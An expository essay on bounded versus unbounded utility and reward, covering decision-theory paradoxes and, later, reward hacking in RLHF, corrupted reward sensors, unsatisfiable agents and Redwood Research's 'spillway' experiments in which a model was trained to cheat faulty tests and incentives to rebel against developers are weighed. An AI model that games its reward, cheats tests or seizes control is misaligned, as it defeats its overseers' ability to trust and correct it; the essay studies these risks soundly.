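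The argument needs d to be finite. If values can grow without limit, two sets of guesses may be infinitely far apart, and multiplying an infinite distance by 0.9 does not reduce it. The Bellman equation may then have false solutions. In an endless corridor with no rewards, where the agent moves one cell to the right at each step, the true value of every cell is 0. But the values 1, 1.11, 1.23 and so on, each 1/0.9 times the one before, also satisfy the equation, because each cell's value is 0.9 times the value of the next. These values predict a reward that never arrives, and an agent that starts with them will never correct them by updating. Requiring values to be bounded excludes them.

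In a finite environment with a fixed reward for each state and action, the rewards are bounded because there are only finitely many. In some infinite environments, mathematicians can relax the requirement by giving distant states less weight when they measure the gap between two sets of guesses. In the endless corridor, dividing the difference at cell n by 1.05ⁿ still gives a contraction, with a factor of 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945. This allows rewards that grow like n but still excludes the false solutions, which grow faster than 1.05ⁿ.

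An agent that doesn't know its environment must estimate these averages from experience. Q-learning does this by adjusting its estimates after every step, using the latest reward. In 1992, Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that Q-learning converges to the right values in a finite Markov decision process. They assumed bounded rewards, but later proofs need only a limit on the rewards' variance. Boundedness is therefore a convenient condition for learning and planning that can often be weakened.

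### Uncertainty over every computable environment

Discounting reduces the weight of late rewards, but it does nothing about rewards that are large and improbable. Suppose that outcome n has probability 2⁻ⁿ and utility 3ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3, …. Each outcome contributes 1.5ⁿ to the expected utility. These contributions keep growing, so the expected utility is infinite even though every outcome has a finite utility. If we cap the utilities at 100, the expected utility falls to about 18.4. It would also be finite if the probabilities shrank faster, for example in proportion to 4⁻ⁿ, because each contribution would then be three quarters of the one before.

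An agent like AIXI can't count on its probabilities to shrink that fast, because it weights environments by program length, and a very short program can describe an enormous number. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, an unfinished note, works out an example for someone who values each happy life equally. A program reproduces everything the agent has observed so far, then simulates a happy human life m↑↑↑m times, where the arrows stand for repeated towers of powers. This gives 4 lives for m = 2, and for m = 3 a tower of 3s more than seven trillion levels high. Specifying m takes about log₂ m bits, so the program's weight falls only about as fast as 1/m. The number of lives divided by m grows without limit, so the expected utility diverges.

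The general result comes from the mathematician Peter de Blanc, whose 2007 paper *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* treats the environment as an unknown function from natural numbers to natural numbers. The agent has tried some inputs and is considering a new one, k. It assigns a positive probability to every computable function that fits its data, and a program must be able to compute a positive lower bound for each of these probabilities. A computable, unbounded utility function assigns a utility to every possible output.

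The proof starts from a list of all programs. Let B(x) be the largest number that any program up to number x on the list outputs on input k, ignoring programs that never finish. For every computable function f, B(x) > f(x) for infinitely many x. Suppose instead that B(x) > f(x) for only finitely many x, for some computable f. Then adding a large enough constant to f gives a computable function F that is always greater than B. But we can write a program that computes its own position p on the list and then outputs F(p). So B(p) is at least F(p), which contradicts F being always greater than B.

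The next step turns each program into a hypothesis about the environment. For inputs that the agent has already tried, the hypothesis repeats the known outputs. For any other input, it runs the original program on k to get a number, then searches for an output whose utility has an absolute value at least that large. Because this conversion is mechanical, the probability of each hypothesis has a computable lower limit, so 1 divided by that probability has a computable upper limit. B exceeds this upper limit infinitely often. Each time, some hypothesis has a utility whose absolute value is at least 1 divided by its probability, so its probability times its utility is at least 1 in absolute value. The expected utility is a sum with infinitely many such terms, so it cannot converge.

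A bounded utility always has a finite expectation, so a computable utility function gives this agent well-defined expected utilities exactly when the function is bounded. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc extended the argument to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, as AIXI does, and whose utility function applies to the infinite sequence of everything it perceives. If some finite stretches of perception guarantee arbitrarily high utility, and a program can recognise them, every policy has an expected utility that is either infinite or undefined. If other stretches also guarantee arbitrarily low utility, the expected utility is always undefined. The agent then has no basis for choosing one policy over another.

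More evidence does not solve the problem. The environments that cause it reproduce the whole history so far, whatever it was, and only then deliver the enormous utility. They fit the data perfectly, so Bayes' rule never lowers their probability.

de Blanc regards one of his own assumptions as philosophically questionable. A utility function over perceptions is like caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family itself. For a reward maximiser, however, the assumption holds by definition, because the reward is part of what the agent perceives and the return depends on nothing else. Discounting doesn't help if rewards can outgrow it. An environment can deliver an enormous reward at the very next step, before any discounting applies, or it can multiply a later reward by enough to make up for the delay.

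Whether the theorem applies depends on whether the return is bounded. If the limit on rewards rises slowly, so that the reward at step t is at most t, the return with γ = 0.9 still can't exceed 100, and expected returns are finite. If the limit is 2^t, the return is unbounded and the theorem applies. A fixed limit on each reward, combined with discounting, is therefore a simple way to bound the return, but not the only one.

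De Blanc lists other ways to avoid the result. The agent could consider fewer environments, but it might exclude the true one. Its utility function could depend on more than its perceptions, although a similar theorem might hold there. The utility function could also be uncomputable. His example sets the utility of a sequence equal to the length of its shortest description, which is unbounded but has finite expectations. No program could calculate this utility, and few people would want it as a goal. He suggests a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution.

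### The St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging

The same difficulty appeared in the eighteenth century. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives 2ⁿ dollars if this takes n tosses. The chance of needing exactly n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible number of tosses adds one dollar to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite. Yet half of all players win $2, three quarters win no more than $4, and only one in 16 wins $25 or more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the problem to Nicolaus Bernoulli, whose cousin Daniel published it in 1738. An earlier version of the entry quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking's estimate that few people would pay even $25 to play.

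A limit on the prize makes the game's expected value finite. If the bank can pay no more than 2²⁰ dollars, or about a million, the game is worth $21. Daniel Bernoulli proposed instead that each further dollar is worth less to someone who already has many. If utility is the logarithm of the winnings, the game is worth exactly as much as a guaranteed $4. But the logarithm has no upper limit, so large enough prizes make the expected utility infinite again. Prizes of 2^(2ⁿ) dollars ($4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on) do this because their utility is proportional to 2ⁿ. Any unbounded utility function allows such a game, an observation that *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) traces back at least to Karl Menger in 1934.

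Infinite expected utility leads to strange preferences, though it is not a contradiction in itself. The game is better than every prize it can give, since each prize is finite. Someone who has already won would therefore swap the winnings, however large, for a ticket to a new game, even though that ticket is no better than the first one. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this violates the plausible principle that an option must be better than a gamble if it is better than everything the gamble could yield.

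Pascal's mugging shows that very large finite utilities can cause trouble even when every expectation is finite. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in 2007, and Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, told it as a dialogue. A mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in a thousand, and he refuses even when the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents, because he thinks so large a repayment is much less likely. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has such powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days for it. The expected gain is nearly 100 happy days, so Pascal, whose utility function is unbounded, hands over the wallet.

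A bound protects Pascal only if it is low enough. If no number of extra days could be worth more to him than a million days, the offer would be worth at most a ten-billionth of a day, and he would keep his wallet. If the limit were 10²⁰ days, he would still hand it over. His refusal of the mugger's earlier offer suggests that he could also protect himself by lowering the probability of a promise at least as fast as the promised amount rises. This works against a mugger whose promises depend on ordinary wealth, but an agent that weights hypotheses by their length cannot do it for every promise. De Blanc proved that some payoffs grow faster than any computable lower limit on their probabilities falls.

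### Christiano's impossibility results

The problem in these examples could come from calculating expected utilities. In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, Paul Christiano (2022) uses neither that calculation nor utility functions. He starts with preferences between lotteries, which assign probabilities to possible outcomes, and shows that three conditions on those preferences cannot all hold, even without assuming that the preferences are complete or transitive.

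One premise, antisymmetry, is that nobody prefers A to B and also B to A. Another is that there is an endless series of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈ and so on, each more than twice as good as the last relative to a baseline outcome X₀. This means that an even chance of X₀ or X₂ is better than a certainty of X₁, an even chance of X₀ or X₄ is better than a certainty of X₂, and so on. An even chance of X₀ or X₁ is also better than X₀. The last premise, dominance, is that if the prizes in a lottery are themselves lotteries, replacing every prize with a better one while keeping the probabilities the same makes the lottery better, even if it has infinitely many prizes.

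We can replace each prize in a lottery much like the St Petersburg game with an even chance of two others, as in the table.

| Prize | Probability | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| X₀ | 1/2 | Even chance of X₀ or X₁ |
| X₁ | 1/4 | Even chance of X₀ or X₂ |
| X₂ | 1/8 | Even chance of X₀ or X₄ |
| X₄ | 1/16 | Even chance of X₀ or X₈ |
| … | … | … |

Every replacement is an improvement, so by dominance, the new lottery is better than the original. But it gives each outcome the same probability as the original. The chance of X₀ is half of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1/2. The chance of X₁ is half of 1/2, or 1/4, the chance of X₂ is half of 1/4, or 1/8, and so on. The lottery is therefore better than itself, which contradicts antisymmetry.

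If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a weaker form of dominance is enough for a contradiction. It requires only that a mixture of lotteries be better than a fixed outcome if every lottery in it is better than that outcome, and worse if every one is worse. Suppose a lottery has outcomes with utilities of 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on relative to the baseline, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The outcomes contribute 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.69, 2.53 and so on to the expected utility. Pairing these terms from the start gives −0.25, −0.56 and so on, all negative, so the lottery is worse than the baseline. Setting the 0.5 aside and pairing the rest gives 0.5, 0.375, 0.84 and so on, all positive, so the same lottery is better than the baseline.

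In a further version, Christiano replaces dominance with a principle he finds even harder to give up: someone who is indifferent between X and each of several lotteries is also indifferent between X and a mixture of them. Utilities of 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, with the same probabilities, contribute 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, .... Pairing these terms from the start makes the lottery as good as the baseline, but leaving the first term unpaired and pairing the rest makes it better. This version also assumes transitivity and that a mixture of two unequal options lies strictly between them.

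Christiano says the easiest response is to reject unbounded utilities, but he adds that whether utilities are bounded depends on what people want, so a theorist may not be entitled to reject unbounded ones. Someone could instead treat all infinitely good lotteries as incomparable, but they would then not care about doubling the probability of every good outcome if the expectation was already infinite. Ignoring very small probabilities violates dominance even for finite mixtures, because combining lotteries can push an outcome's probability below the threshold. Christiano thinks the most appealing option for someone committed to unbounded utility is to stop representing uncertainty with probabilities.

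Commenters on Christiano's post suggest a less drastic remedy, which is to keep unbounded utilities but exclude any lottery whose extremely good or bad outcomes are too probable for its expected utility to be finite. Mixtures of finitely many lotteries would still be allowed, but Christiano's proofs would fail because they depend on infinite mixtures. This is consistent, and the version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem that covers only finite gambles does not require a bound either. Christiano replies that our actual uncertainty about the universe already resembles the St Petersburg game, at least for quantities such as the expected number of happy people. De Blanc's theorem supports him for an agent that takes every computable environment seriously, because such an agent faces the lotteries that the commenters would exclude.

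### The case for unbounded utility

Other axioms, such as those the statistician Leonard Savage used to derive probabilities and utilities together from preferences, do imply that utility is bounded. *Utility need not be bounded* argues that this settles little, because anyone who prefers Savage's axioms for yielding a bound needs an independent reason to believe in the bound, or the argument is circular. Yudkowsky objects more directly in a passage that Christiano quotes in a comment under his own post: "The utility function is not up for grabs." Yudkowsky values life without any upper limit, and he won't change that preference just because it is inconvenient for decision theory.

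Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the drawback of a bound with a series of offers. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the prize is 10^50,000 years, but the probability of getting it is less than 1 in 10²¹. Accepting every trade seems reckless, but it is hard to say which one to refuse. Anyone whose preferences are transitive must either refuse some such trade, however large the increase in the prize, or accept almost certain death for a tiny chance of a vast reward. Under expected value theory, a bound on value leads to the refusal, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity, and the absence of a bound leads to recklessness.

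A timid agent is nearly indifferent between very large goods. Suppose that 10¹⁰ years of happy life come extremely close to the upper limit on value. In one gamble, heads brings 10¹⁰ happy years and tails brings an hour of misery. In another, heads brings 10⁸⁰ happy years and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. A timid agent may prefer the first gamble, because the extra second of misery matters more to it than the additional happy years. The probabilities are ordinary, so we can't dismiss this result by distrusting very small probabilities.

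Beckstead and Thomas also describe a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A new design saves 10,000 lives if the ticket wins, except that one win in a hundred saves only 999. This looks like a clear improvement. After 1,000 such changes, each multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller by one, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and one win in a hundred saves nobody. If each change was an improvement, the final raffle must be better than the first. Someone whose utility is close enough to its limit at 1,000 lives must deny this, because the small loss of probability outweighs any gain in the number of lives.

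Where to place the limit is also arbitrary. Its numerical value means nothing by itself, since utility has no natural unit, but how quickly utility approaches it can change which option is better. Suppose that y years of life have a utility of y/(y + c), which never reaches 1. With c = 100, a certain 100 years has a utility of 0.5 and is better than an even chance of 1,000 years, which has an expected utility of 0.45. With c = 1,000, the certain 100 years has a utility of only 0.09, and the gamble, at 0.25, is better. The mathematical arguments for a bound give no reason to prefer either value of c.

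Some goals seem to have no limit. On the most natural reading of utilitarianism, improving a million lives is a million times as good as improving one life by the same amount. Beckstead and Thomas find a lower limit even less plausible than an upper one, because additional years of suffering do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate. A bound on utility also makes the value of helping people here depend on what has happened elsewhere. If a great many people in distant galaxies have lived wonderful lives, the total may already be close to its limit, and relieving poverty on Earth would then have almost no value.

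These objections count against a bound on what is ultimately valuable, but unbounded utility has problems too. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless view must give up one of two plausible dominance principles, and that under weak assumptions it ranks any chance of an infinite good above every finite good. They leave the dilemma open. De Blanc's theorem gives agent designers a more practical reason for a bound, since an agent that considers every computable environment needs some limit on its return to be able to act on its expectations.

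How much of the objectors' case applies depends on whether the limit is on the reward in each step or on the total. Suppose a rescue robot's reward is one thousandth of the number of people it saves in a step, up to a maximum of 1. The robot gains nothing by saving 2,000 people in one step instead of 1,000, which is an example of timidity. But if it saved hundreds of people yesterday, it still earns as much for saving one person today, because the return is the sum of the rewards and past rewards do not reduce later ones. Under Legg and Hutter's limit on the total, once the robot has received 0.99, all its remaining rescues together can earn at most 0.01, however many people still need help.

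## What a bound on reward protects against, and what it does not

A fixed maximum keeps expected returns finite. It may also limit the damage from an incorrect reward, since no single error can be worth more than the maximum. The amount of protection depends on the kind of error.

### Rare but enormous errors

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. Because the reward model makes mistakes, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original language model, hoping that the scores are reliable for the kinds of answers it already gave. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this penalty can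 fail completely. They write the proxy reward for an answer as

U = V + X

where V is the answer's true utility and X is the reward model's error. Training maximises the average of U minus a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities P have moved from the original probabilities Q:

KL = the sum, over all answers, of P × ln(P/Q)

The divergence is 0 if nothing has changed, and it rises steeply if the model often gives answers that it almost never gave before.

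The outcome depends on how quickly the probability of an error larger than x falls as x grows. The distribution has a heavy tail if this probability eventually falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−ax) with a > 0, and a light tail otherwise. Suppose training raises the probability of an answer with an error above a threshold t to 10/t. Such answers then contribute at least t × 10/t = 10 to the average error, whatever t is. The table shows the divergence this change causes for one heavy-tailed and one light-tailed distribution.

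| Threshold t | New share of answers above t | KL if the original share was 1/t³ (heavy) | KL if the original share was e^(−t) (light) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

With the heavy tail, the model can get the same gain for almost no penalty by making its exploits rarer and more extreme. The same is true for a gain of 1,000 or a million. If true utility has a light tail, its average hardly changes, because the model otherwise behaves as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist but not that training will find them, and they think a real training run would more likely drift far from the original model.

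A bound on each reward removes these policies. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, turning 1% of answers into exploits can raise the average by at most 0.01. To gain more, the model must exploit the error more often, which increases the penalty. But the bound must be low. A language model with a limited output length has finitely many possible outputs, so its rewards always have a maximum, but a maximum of a billion would help little.

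The bound must also apply to each reward separately. Suppose one answer in 100 scores 10,000 and the others score 0, for an average of 100. Capping each score at 1 reduces the average to 0.01, but capping only the average reduces it to 1, which is still the highest possible score. Kwa and colleagues warn that if a developer applies a bounded function to the expected reward and the errors have heavy tails, all near-optimal policies are useless. Once rare exploits have brought the average close to its ceiling, the model can improve only by reducing the penalty for departing from its original behavior, which is smallest when that behavior doesn't change.

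Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on thousands of random strings and on texts written by another model. Most of the scores roughly followed a normal distribution, which has a light tail, although the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.24, compared with about 0.33 for the language model's usual answers. The language model was so unlikely to write this string that using it for 1% of answers would have caused a divergence of 13.35 while raising the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so it could have missed worse ones.

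If the errors have light tails and are independent of true utility, and utility has no maximum, weakening the penalty can raise average utility without limit. But real errors may depend on the quality of the answer, and then light tails do not guarantee this improvement. In one counterexample, the reward is exact for very good and very bad answers but has large random errors for mediocre ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet almost all the highest-scoring answers are mediocre. A cap would not change this, because those answers would still score at least as high as any others.

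### Capped rewards in language-model training

Fu, Zhao and colleagues tested bounded rewards on a small language model, Gemma2-2B, in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025). They trained it on about 33,000 examples with a reward model that picked the better of two answers about 70% of the time. They capped the reward, so any score above the cap counted as the cap. Lowering the cap reduced the reward model's scores but improved the answers, according to another language model used as a judge.

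They then replaced the hard ceiling with a smooth curve, the sigmoid:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

Here r is the score of the new answer, and r_ref is the score of an answer to the same prompt from the model before reinforcement learning. Equal scores give a reward of 0.5, and leads of 2, 4 and 6 points give about 0.88, 0.98 and 0.998, so the first improvements raise the reward much more than later ones. The reward is also the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new answer is better. The table compares this method with some alternatives after one pass through the training data. The win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won against the earlier model on a standard benchmark, adjusted for length.

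| Treatment of the reward | Limits on the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid of the lead | 0 to 1 | 70.8% |
| Rescaling by the lowest and highest scores so far | 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
| Averaging the weights of five reward models | None | 60.7% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | Maximum of 0, no minimum | 47.6% |
| No treatment | None | 0.1% |
| Clipping to one standard deviation around the running average | Limits that move | 0.0% |

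Clipping probably failed because its limits followed the average reward. As the model learned to exploit the reward, the average rose, and so did the upper limit. Averaging five reward models succeeded, which shows that a better reward can help even without a bound. When training continued for a second pass, the win rates of the averaging and rescaling methods fell, while the sigmoid's stayed high.

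The collapse without treatment doesn't show that the errors had heavy tails. Strengthening the KL penalty also improved the answers, which we would not expect from Kwa and colleagues' theory if rare, enormous errors were the main problem. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's estimated probability of a win matched the judge's verdicts fairly well up to about 0.8 but was less reliable above that. The sigmoid gives the language model little incentive to push the estimate into the less reliable range. Fu and colleagues also think bounded rewards help by making returns easier to predict, since the training algorithm, PPO, relies on a second network to estimate them.

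Later tests support this explanation but show that the benefit varies by model and algorithm. Fu and colleagues trained four base models on a different dataset. With PPO, the win rate of the larger Gemma2-9B fell to zero without the sigmoid, but training stayed stable with it. Llama3.1-8B also collapsed without the sigmoid but kept a win rate above 60% with it. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse either way. The sigmoid made less difference with GRPO, an algorithm that does not use a separate network to estimate returns. Llama's win rate ended at about 62% with the sigmoid and 52% without it, while Qwen's was slightly higher without it, at 84% against 81%.

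Two of the researchers checked 200 comparisons and put the trained model's win rate at 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the automated judge's 68.5%. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to improve the best model reached during training. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training before it gets worse.

### When clipping changes the goal

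A cap reduces all large rewards as if they were errors, including the ones that are real. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes a system that learned seven video games with very different scoring scales. Its designers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 so that they could use one learning rate for all the games. They noted that the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. Clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which has the same effect on whole-number scores, became common in later Atari research. As *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out, an agent trained this way cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000.

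Clipping can change which strategy is best. If a mothership is worth 1,000 points and an ordinary plane is worth 100, a clipped agent gains twice as much from shooting two planes as from shooting the mothership. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) introduced Pop-Art, which adjusts the scale of the learning targets during training so that clipping is unnecessary. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership to reach the next level, while the clipped agent ignored it. The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped agent in 32 of 57 games. The median difference in scores was 0.4% in its favour, and the mean difference was 34%.

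Clipping often works well even though it changes the goal. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) attributes this to the design of Atari games, many of which happen to suit an agent that collects as many rewards as possible regardless of their size. Simply removing clipping did not work in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), where agents trained on all the games without clipping or Pop-Art learned nothing on at least half of them.

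In other settings, rare large rewards may matter most. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, where profits and losses have heavy tails. Suppose a trade has a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000. It loses about 9 on average, but after clipping to the range from −1 to 1, it appears to gain 0.98 on average. An agent trained on the clipped reward would make this trade as often as it could.

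Bounding reward with a smooth curve such as the sigmoid also changes the goal. A model that always leads by 1.5 points gets an average reward of 0.82. A model that leads by 4 points half the time and by 0 otherwise has a higher average lead, 2 points, but a lower average reward, 0.74. If the scores measured true utility, the sigmoid would favour the worse model. Dividing every reward by a known maximum avoids this problem because it preserves all comparisons, but if the maximum is very large, ordinary rewards become too small to learn from easily.

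### Why a bounded agent is never finished

*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a web supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a limit on reward does not give an agent a point at which it has enough. One example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to paint a particular car red. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 if the car is red and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is the probability that the car is red. Once that probability is 0.99, the agent can still raise it by inspecting the paint again, building defences around the car, or stopping anyone who might repaint it. Raising it to 0.999 adds 0.009 to the expected reward, and if the extra work carries no penalty, an agent that maximises expected reward will do it.

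The bound still affects which risks are worth taking. Suppose doing nothing more gives the agent an expected reward of 0.99, while a drastic plan gives 0.999 if it works and 0 if it fails. The plan is worthwhile only if it works with a probability above 99.1%. If success could instead give 1,000 times the reward of doing nothing more, a 1% chance of success would be enough. A bound therefore discourages gambles by an agent that is already doing well, but not plans that are almost certain to work or gambles by an agent that otherwise expects a reward close to 0.

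Other features of the goal can make the agent stop. If each further inspection subtracts 0.01 from the reward, the agent won't make one that adds only 0.009. If the task ends on Friday, the agent gains nothing by defending the car after that. A designer could also build an agent that accepts any plan with an expected reward of at least 0.99, but that agent would no longer be a maximiser and might accept a drastic plan. All these remedies are additions to the bound. The web supplement adds that an agent with many goals is not satisfied while it can still advance even one of them, though this depends on what the remaining goal requires.

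### A false reading at the maximum

A cap limits how large a false reward can be, but a false reward can still be the largest one available. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem with rewards between 0 and 1. In its model, each state has a true reward, which expresses what the designers want, and an observed reward, which the agent receives. A corruption function turns the true reward into the observed one, and in most states the two are equal. But a house robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives a reading of 1, although the true reward is 0. If cleaning gives a reading of 0.9, a robot that maximises observed reward will stay in the shower.

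Without some limit on how rewards can be corrupted, no amount of learning can solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows the true rewards. Suppose the robot can stand in the shower or bake cakes. In one world, showering has a true reward of 1 and baking has 0. In another, the true rewards are reversed, but the corruption also differs, so the robot observes the same rewards in both and can't tell which world it is in. If it showers for a fraction f of the time, its regret per step is 1 − f in the first world and f in the second. Its regret is therefore at least 1/2 in one of the worlds, which is half the regret of the worst possible policy.

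The general theorem extends this argument to every environment in the model. For each world, there is another with the same observations in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r. The true rewards a policy earns in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. Any policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst policy. The proof relies on rewards being bounded, so bounding them does not avoid this result.

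The designers must therefore know something about the corruption. They may know that at most a few states are corrupt, that many states have high true rewards, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even then, an agent that maximises observed reward can miss almost all the true reward it could have earned, because it may settle in a corrupt state. An agent that tries to infer the true reward can also fail.

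Everitt and colleagues' remedy is quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent explores, lists every state whose observed reward is above a threshold, picks one at random and stays there. If one state in 1,000 is corrupt and the agent uses the best threshold, about 0.968, then at least 32 states qualify under their assumptions. The chance of picking the corrupt one is at most about 3%, and any other choice gives a true reward of at least 0.968. The average true reward is therefore at least about 0.94, and the regret is at most about 0.06. Random choice helps because the agent is no more likely to pick the state with the false maximum than any other state above the threshold, whereas a maximiser would seek it out.

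They tested this in a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9. The table shows average rewards over 100 runs of a million steps each, for Q-learning and for a quantiliser with a threshold of 0.8.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning, observed | Q-learning, true | Quantiliser, observed | Quantiliser, true |
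|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The quantiliser did much better than Q-learning when there were several good tiles, but its results varied widely between runs. With one goal tile it did poorly, and a threshold of 0.2 raised its true reward only to 0.38. In larger problems, an agent usually chooses between policies rather than places to stay, and many policies may get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues describe a version that requires the policies to get their reward from different states, but it needs too much data and computation to be practical.

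Better evidence can solve the problem more directly. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower, instead of relying on the sensor that the shower disrupts. If at most q states are corrupt, independent reports about the shower from more than 2q states are enough, because most of them must be correct.

### Guaranteeing the full score

A developer could also remove the incentive to cheat by guaranteeing the maximum reward. In 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research set out the idea in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* and developed it in *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, named after the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. Before reinforcement learning, developers would teach a language model to want a high score on its current task, up to a maximum of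 1. If faulty training tasks then reward cheating, the hope is that training strengthens this limited desire instead of a more dangerous one. When people use the model, developers would tell it that it will score 1 whatever it does. Cheating would then gain it nothing, and its other motives, which may include a wish to help, could guide its behaviour.

The guarantee addresses both the agent that is never finished and the false reading, since neither more work nor a hijacked sensor can improve on a certain score of 1. But it works only if the model believes it. Suppose an honest attempt would normally score 0 and cheating would score 1. If the model thinks the guarantee is 95% likely to hold, honesty has an expected score of 0.95, so cheating still gains 0.05. A model that cares only about its score will cheat, but a fairly weak wish to be honest could now outweigh that gain. Redwood Research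 therefore wants the model to trust its developers' promises about scores, to be satisfiable, and to keep these traits during use.

The same reasoning applies to a model that might try to take control from its developers. If cooperation gives it 99% of what it wants and it is 90% sure that the developers will keep their promise, it has reason to rebel only if its chance of success is above about 89%. Redwood Research accepts that this would not restrain a vastly superhuman system that was confident of success. It also would not help if the model had ambitious goals that a score could not satisfy, and satisfying its desire for a score might even free it to pursue them. A satisfied model might also put in less effort. Developers could guarantee a score of only 0.99 and make the rest depend on performance, but this would restore a small incentive to cheat.

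*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* reports a first test on Llama 3.3 70B. The experimenters gave the model synthetic documents about a fictional AI with the intended desire for a score, and 200 examples of that AI deciding to cheat. They then trained the model on 93 programming problems whose faulty tests rejected correct programs, so it could get the full reward only by cheating. During this training, they told it in the prompt that the desire was unsatisfied. On ten new problems, they told it in the prompt that it had a guaranteed score of 1, and it cheated about 10% of the time. Without the 200 examples, it cheated about 100% of the time.

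The experimenters also tried inoculation prompting, asking the model to cheat during training so that it is less likely to cheat when nobody asks. A general request left cheating at about 50% on the new problems, while a request that named the exact trick reduced it to about 0%. This comparison favours the spillway method, which had extra training beforehand. All the training problems were faulty, so training taught the model nothing useful, and not training it would have worked best.

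The low rate of cheating does not show that the model was satisfied. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the post suggested that it may simply have learned to cheat under one prompt and not another. They proposed testing prompts that differed by only a few words, and giving the 200 examples to a model that had not seen the synthetic documents. The experimenters also found evidence that the model had not learned the intended motive. When the prompt said its desire was unsatisfied, it cheated even on simple problems with correct tests, where an honest solution would have earned full score.

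## What a reward of zero means when an episode can end

Bounding rewards fixes the two ends of the scale but not where zero lies between them. The position of zero makes no difference if the interaction never ends. If it can end, the agent gets zero for every step after the end, so adding the same amount to every reward before then can reverse the agent's preferences.

### When the zero point is arbitrary

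Suppose a designer adds a constant c to every reward. An endless return G becomes

G + c + γc + γ²c + … = G + c/(1 − γ)

Every endless return changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, each return rises by 10. If an episode ends after T steps, the sum stops there, and the return becomes

G + c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

This change depends on T. With the same numbers, it is 1 for a one-step episode, 4.10 for five steps and 6.51 for ten. The shift is still harmless if every episode has the same length, but not if the agent can influence the length.

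For example, an agent can either stay where it is and receive 0.5 per step forever, or leave and end the episode. With γ = 0.9, staying is worth 5 and leaving is worth 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, staying is worth −5 and leaving is still worth 0, so the agent leaves. This does not conflict with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which lets us add the same constant to the utility of every history, because the subtraction lowers the utility of the long history by 10 and leaves that of the short one unchanged.

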